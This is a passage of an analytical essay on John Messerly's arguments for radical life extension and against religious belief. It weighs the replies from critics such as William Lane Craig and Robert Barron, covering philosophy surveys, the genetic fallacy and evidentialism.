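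I don't think this is enough to justify a ban, and Messerly has a good argument against one. Wanting other people to keep living a certain way does not normally entitle anyone to stop them from changing, especially when stopping them would lead to their deaths. But McKibben would lose something real, and the freedom to refuse a pill would not make up for it.

Messerly concedes an important point to the critics. The technologies that might make us immortal also bring robotic police and unmanned planes, he writes, and "there is no risk-free way to proceed". This also partly answers Joy, since giving up research would harm people too, such as Kurzweil's cancer patients. Still, some risks are much worse than others. Many people would die if a cure for ageing were delayed, but research could resume later, whereas nobody could undo an extinction. Messerly says that the future will come regardless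 and that all we can do is our best, which for Joy included deciding which research to leave alone.

### The motives of the defenders of death

Messerly also gives reasons to be suspicious of his opponents. Churches offer immortality, so a working treatment would threaten their business, much as evidence about cancer threatened tobacco companies. Other people have built their whole outlook around death and an afterlife, and would find that outlook painful to give up. He quotes the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce on how tenaciously people cling to their existing beliefs.

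Some of this may well be true, and it could help explain why opposition is so fierce. But it doesn't answer any of the arguments, and treating it as an answer would commit the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a belief because of where it came from. In the tobacco case, the companies' financial interest was a good reason to check their claims, but studies of smokers proved those claims wrong. Fukuyama's argument about inequality contains nothing comparable to check, and readers can assess it without knowing anything about him. Neither his argument nor McKibben's love of this world depends on an afterlife.

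The suspicion applies to both sides. Companies that sell life extension profit from people's hope for it, and people who fear dying have an obvious motive to believe that science will save them.

### Death and complete meaning

Near the end of the essay, Messerly claims that death "eradicates the possibility of complete meaning for individuals", and that this is reason enough to want immortality for all conscious beings. Because he says "complete", he need not deny that a teacher who dies at 80 had a meaningful life, since she still taught her pupils. He claims that her life could have had more meaning if death had not cut it short.

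If that is all he means, it supports a longer life but not necessarily an endless one. If he means that any death rules out complete meaning, then a pill that stops ageing won't be enough. People who never aged could still die in accidents, and on the usual cosmological forecast the universe will eventually be unable to support life.

Even literal immortality might not help. The English philosopher Bernard Williams argued in the 1970s that an endless life would eventually become unbearably dull, unless the person changed so much that it was no longer clear who had survived. Messerly could reply that posthumans would have far greater capacities and not run out of things to do. But in a 2016 article, which Live Forever Club's *How Science Can Make Us Immortal* (2016) summarises, he expects our descendants to resemble us about as much as we resemble the amino acids from which we sprang. A being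 that different from Messerly might have a wonderful life, but it is much less clear that the life would be his. Immortality can give complete meaning to the individuals who now want it only if they themselves survive.

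## The blog Reason and Meaning and the dispute over religion

Messerly was blogging daily at Reason and Meaning by November 2014, according to the author note under "Death should be optional" in Salon. The blog was still active in 2026. Some posts are his own essays or recollections, such as the February 2026 post on Aristotle. Others discuss a new book or reprint another writer's essay, and he sometimes replies to readers.

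The blog presents so much of other people's work that a reader can easily credit Messerly with views he only reports. In the 2026 post on superintelligence, for example, he reports Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction of disaster and adds only his own verdict on it.

Oxford University Press includes the blog among its web links for a chapter of *Philosophy Here and Now*, an introductory textbook by Lewis Vaughn. The links also include the entries on the meaning of life in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Unlike the blog, those entries are refereed, so the publisher is recommending the blog to beginners without endorsing it as scholarship.

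### "Religion's smart-people problem"

Messerly's most disputed essay, *Religion's smart-people problem*, appeared in Salon in December 2014. He opens by asking "Should you believe in a God?" and argues that the answer is no. He first reports that few philosophers and leading scientists believe, then explains religious belief as a product of evolution and upbringing. He gives three reasons why some educated people profess it anyway, and concludes that believers have the burden of proof and have not met it.

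Grania (2014) recommended the essay in *Bad reasons for believing*, posted on the blog Why Evolution Is True on 22 December, but noted that regular readers would already know most of its points. Christian writers were much less friendly, and the replies continued for years. American Thinker's *Is Religion Anti-Intellectual?* (2019) claimed that people's answers to Messerly's opening question largely determine their views on border walls, abortion and national defence. This claim fits poorly with the views of the American Catholic bishops, who oppose both abortion and the border wall.

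### What the surveys show

Messerly puts the share of theists at about 14% among English-speaking professional philosophers and about 7% among members of the National Academy of Sciences, which elects leading American scientists. He adds that "nothing definitely follows about the truth of a belief" from what most philosophers or scientists think, but suggests that the figures might make believers uncomfortable.

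In *Religion's Smart People Problem* (2015), an episode of the Reasonable Faith podcast, William Lane Craig, who also criticised Messerly's book on the meaning of life, attacked the figures. Messerly names no source for the 14%, but Craig says it is the 2009 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers for PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, and he is surely right. They invited 1,972 philosophers from 99 departments, and 931 replied. Craig complains that almost all the departments were secular, and that nobody asked him or his colleagues at Talbot, a Christian theology school in California with 17 philosophers on its campus. He also cites the sociologist Rodney Stark's rule that a survey with a response rate below 85% cannot be trusted.

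Few voluntary surveys would pass Stark's test, and the low response rate matters only if theists were much less likely than atheists to reply. In the published results, 14.6% of respondents (about 136 people) accepted or leaned towards theism, and 72.8% accepted or leaned towards atheism. Theists would have been a majority of everyone invited only if about 82% of the 1,041 people who didn't reply were theists. Adding all 17 Talbot philosophers to the theists would raise the theist share only to about 16%.

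Craig's complaint about the choice of departments is stronger. Most of the 99 were leading research departments, so they can't represent all English-speaking philosophers. Bourget and Chalmers repeated the survey in 2020 and invited a much wider range of departments. Nearly 19% of respondents accepted or leaned towards theism and about 67% towards atheism. Only 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers invited took part, so the newer result is more open to the objection that those who replied may not be typical. Still, it suggests that Messerly's figure was a little low for the profession as a whole and that he was right about the large majority.

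For scientists' beliefs, Craig prefers a 2009 survey by the Pew Research Center, in which 51% of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science believed in God or a higher power and 41% did not. Both this and Messerly's 7% can be correct, because the surveys covered different groups and asked different questions. The association is open to anyone who pays the subscription, whereas the Academy elects its members. The 7% almost certainly comes from a 1998 survey by Edward Larson and Larry Witham, who asked about a personal God who answers prayer. Pew's 51% combined 33% who believed in God with 18% who believed only in a universal spirit or higher power. Pew's combined figure for the American public was about 95%, so scientists were far less religious than the public even in the survey Craig prefers.

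Craig adds that the share of believing scientists has hardly changed since 1914. That is roughly true of scientists in general, but not of the most eminent. The psychologist James Leuba found in 1914 that nearly 28% of leading scientists believed in a personal God, four times the share that Larson and Witham found in the Academy.

### Why the experts might disbelieve

The Catholic bishop Robert Barron accepts the 14% but denies that it reflects the quality of the arguments. In *Does Religion Really Have a "Smart-People Problem"?*, published on Strange Notions, he argues that a few atheists who control hiring and tenure can turn a whole department atheist by appointing people who agree with them and discouraging students from defending theism. He thinks the next generation then takes atheism for granted. His example is the philosophy departments of leading Catholic universities, which he says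 were overwhelmingly theist in the 1950s and are now largely atheist.

This could happen, but Barron gives no evidence about actual appointments. A department might also have become less religious because it stopped favouring Catholics and began to hire from the whole profession. Religious colleges select for belief much more openly. Biola University, to which Talbot belongs, requires its teachers to affirm a Christian statement of faith, so a survey there would reveal little about what philosophical argument leads people to believe.

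Barron also says that many philosophers know little about the philosophy of religion. The 2009 survey partly supports treating specialists separately, because about 72% of the respondents who specialised in that field were theists. That December, a post on the Christian group blog What's Wrong with the World (2009) argued that those most likely to know what they are talking about "tend overwhelmingly to believe in God". But there were only 47 such specialists, and believers have more reason to choose the subject. A poll of astrologers would not be good evidence for astrology for the same reason.

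The same question about which comes first applies to Messerly's claim that education weakens faith. He says that educated people often lose a childhood religion, while it is "almost unheard of" for a young unbeliever to find one through study. He offers this as anecdotal evidence, and C. S. Lewis and the geneticist Francis Collins are well-known exceptions. Lewis was an atheist as a teenager and became a Christian as an Oxford don, and Collins converted after taking a doctorate in chemistry. Craig's better evidence is the sociologist Elaine Ecklund's survey of more than 1,600 faculty members at elite American universities. According to Craig, she found that scientists had typically settled their views on God before they chose science. If so, science attracts unbelievers more than it creates them. The Conversation's *Does it matter if atheists are smarter than believers* supports Messerly,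 holding that education, especially in the sciences, tends to reduce belief. Both effects may be real, and they are hard to separate with a survey that questions people only once.

Messerly attributes the long decline of belief among the educated to modern science and to philosophers' agreement that the arguments for gods and souls fail. Craig calls this naive. He thinks modern secularism came mainly from disgust at Europe's religious wars and from the church's alliance with monarchies that democratic movements overthrew. Craig's account explains the secular state better than it explains personal unbelief. The United States, for example, barred an established national church in 1791 but remained very religious.

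Barron also objects to the idea that newer philosophy is better, and lists modern thinkers who he says affirmed God, including Whitehead, Husserl and Wittgenstein. Scholars still argue about whether Wittgenstein did. A list of distinguished believers is the same kind of evidence as Messerly's survey, but it covers fewer people. The near-unanimous belief of medieval scholars is even weaker evidence, because denying God in public was dangerous.

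Expert agreement is most convincing when the experts have examined the evidence independently and could have found out that they were wrong. Philosophers of religion can rarely find this out, since no experiment would settle the dispute. Messerly was therefore right to attach his caveat, and the rule he later quoted from Russell supports it. If 15% to 19% of philosophers disagree with the majority, the experts have not reached agreement, and a layman should not feel certain either way.

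### Explaining belief and refuting it

Messerly next asks why religion appeals to almost every society, and describes two evolutionary answers. Religion may be an adaptation that helped groups survive by cooperating, or a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes. For example, people who survive by working out causes and guessing what others are thinking may start to see a hidden mind behind a storm. He adds that birthplace and parents strongly influence which religion a person follows.

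Craig calls this "a textbook example of the genetic fallacy", which means judging a belief by its origin. The charge is only partly fair. Suppose someone believes that a room is at 20 degrees because the thermometer reads 20, then learns that the thermometer is stuck. The room might still be at 20 degrees, but the reading is no longer a reason to think so. An evolutionary explanation can similarly undermine one argument for religion, that so many people could hardly believe in gods if there were none. If people would have come to believe in gods whether or not any existed, the number of believers is not evidence that gods exist.

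The explanation can't show that there are no gods, but Messerly nearly concludes that. He says that supernatural beliefs are "probably false" because of where they come from, how few of the intelligentsia hold them, and the "problematic nature" of beliefs in gods, souls and afterlives. The first reason only removes a reason to believe, and his own caveat makes the second weak. The third could support the conclusion, but the essay never explains what the problems are. Craig is right that Messerly does not engage with the arguments intelligent believers give.

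Craig also notes that if genes and surroundings explain everyone's beliefs, they explain Messerly's too. Messerly's remarks on science offer a partial answer. Satellite navigation and flu vaccines would not work if the theories behind them were badly wrong, so there is evidence for those theories that does not depend on why people came to believe them. This supports relativity and evolution, but atheism has passed no comparable test, so Messerly still needs an argument for it.

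Messerly uses social statistics to suggest that religion harms people. The least religious countries are generally near the top of a United Nations list of the best places to live, and only the United States, in 13th place, is both highly ranked and strongly religious. The list appears to be the 2009 Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. Messerly concedes that correlation is not causation, then says there are "good reasons to believe" that religion makes lives worse. But he has just suggested that people turn to religion to cope with the stress of lacking a good safety net. If that is correct, hardship produces religion, and the countries at the bottom of the list would be no better off without it.

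One of his comparisons is misleading. He writes that more than three times as many Americans believe in the virgin birth as in evolution. In 2013 Pew polls, 73% believed in the virgin birth and 60% thought that humans had evolved. Messerly's ratio holds only if "evolution" excludes everyone who thinks God guided the process. He also says few theologians take the virgin birth seriously, although it is official Catholic and Orthodox doctrine.

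### Three kinds of educated believer

Messerly's first explanation for religious belief among educated people is that clever people are good at defending what they already believed for other reasons. His second is that some don't believe at all. They may think religion is useful for comfort or social control, or they may fear the consequences of admitting their doubts. His third is that theologians often mean something by "god" that ordinary churchgoers would not recognise, such as a force that raises the universe to higher levels of organisation.

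Deeper Waters, a Christian apologetics blog, objects that Messerly cites no believers on why they believe. It agrees that many believe for flimsy reasons and says it has often criticised them for this. On the podcast, Craig turned the first explanation on Messerly, betting that he was an unbeliever before university and found clever reasons later. Craig had no evidence for this, but the exchange shows that the explanation is weak, because either side can use it against the other and nobody can tell who is rationalising without looking at their reasons.

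The second explanation must be true of some people, including some politicians. *Meta-atheism* (Rey, 2009) offers a related account. Rey taught the standard arguments for God and came to wonder how people as intelligent as Aquinas and Descartes could advance such bad ones. His answer is self-deception, whereas Messerly mostly describes people who know what they are doing. Self-deception is harder to test, because a sincere believer and a self-deceived one would give the same answers to almost any question.

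Barron's reply bears on the third explanation. He says scientists who reject God nearly always imagine God as one more thing inside the universe, for which they have found no evidence. He would reject that God too. By "God" he means whatever explains why there is a universe at all, and he thinks scientific method cannot reach it. Messerly might answer that this proves his point about sophisticated believers. But his examples are process theologians, pantheists and death-of-God theologians, who are few, while Barron is defending the God of Aquinas, who is central to the teaching of a church with more than a billion members. Many of those members may picture God more simply, but Barron doesn't have to defend their picture, just as physicists don't have to defend the popular picture of atoms as tiny billiard balls.

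Barron's definition creates a difficulty, however, because Christians also say that God acted within the universe, above all by raising Jesus from the dead. Historians and doctors can reasonably ask for evidence that this happened.

### Evidence and faith

Messerly says that the person who makes a claim must supply the evidence for it, so nobody has to prove there are no gods, any more than they have to prove there are no invisible elephants. He bases this on evidentialism, the view that it is wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence, which he takes from the Victorian mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford. Clifford described a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship and sends it to sea full of emigrants. It sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford thought the man would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no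 right to believe it was safe.

The philosopher Michael Ruse points out that nobody talks about a duty to believe in the Eiffel Tower, since anyone can go to Paris and look. The existence of God is harder to check, so people can ask what they ought to believe in the meantime. Messerly gives Clifford's reason for a strict answer, which is that our beliefs affect other people and false ones may harm them. This reason applies very well to the shipowner but much less well to a widow who expects to see her husband again, unless her belief leads her to neglect someone. Daniel Greco, whom the link blog Unreasonable quoted in August 2026, defends evidentialism as the ideal of following the evidence, even to "unwelcome places". A person can hold that ideal without accusing the widow of doing wrong.

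Some philosophers reject the demand for evidence. Alvin Plantinga, an American Christian, argued that people reasonably believe many things without inferring them from evidence, such as that other people have minds, and that belief in God can be reasonable in the same way. Critics object that a believer in invisible elephants could say the same. Plantinga denied that just any belief qualifies, but his critics doubt that he found a standard that includes belief in God and excludes belief in invisible elephants.

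Messerly raises a similar worry about fideism, the view that religious belief may rest on faith alone. If faith is enough, he says, nobody has any reason to prefer one religion to another, or to a superstition. A legal right to hold an opinion is no reason to think it true. This is a good argument against fideists, but his main critics are not fideists. Craig argues that whatever begins to exist has a cause, and that the universe began to exist. Barron defends Aquinas's argument that a series of causes, each depending on another, cannot go back forever. Messerly considers neither argument. He discusses Pascal, William James and Miguel de Unamuno, who defended belief beyond what reason can establish, and calls their proposals "probably the best the religious can muster".

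James had a better case than Messerly allows. Messerly summarizes him as saying that we are sometimes justified in believing ideas that work for us. But James allowed this only when the evidence leaves the question open, the choice matters, and there is no way to avoid choosing. Messerly replies that when reason can't decide, we should be agnostics. James had anticipated this reply with the example of a climber who has to leap a gap to get off a mountain. The climber can't wait for proof that he will make it, and confidence may help him jump. James thought religion was a similar case, because a person who waits for certainty loses any good that belief would have brought, just as an unbeliever does. The comparison is imperfect, since confidence can improve a jump but can't bring a god into existence. But it does show that agnostics may lose something by not believing, which Messerly's reply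 leaves out.

His reply is also hard to reconcile with his claim that religious beliefs are probably false, since an agnostic thinks the question is open. To infer from a lack of evidence that a belief is probably false, Messerly has to say what evidence there would be if it were true. This is easy for an invisible elephant, which would still leave footprints and eat shrubs. A God who wanted everyone to know him would presumably leave clear signs too, so it counts against such a God that some people have sincerely looked and found none. But instruments could not detect Barron's God, so the lack of scientific evidence counts for little against him. To show that this God probably doesn't exist, Messerly would have to find the mistake in Aquinas's argument.
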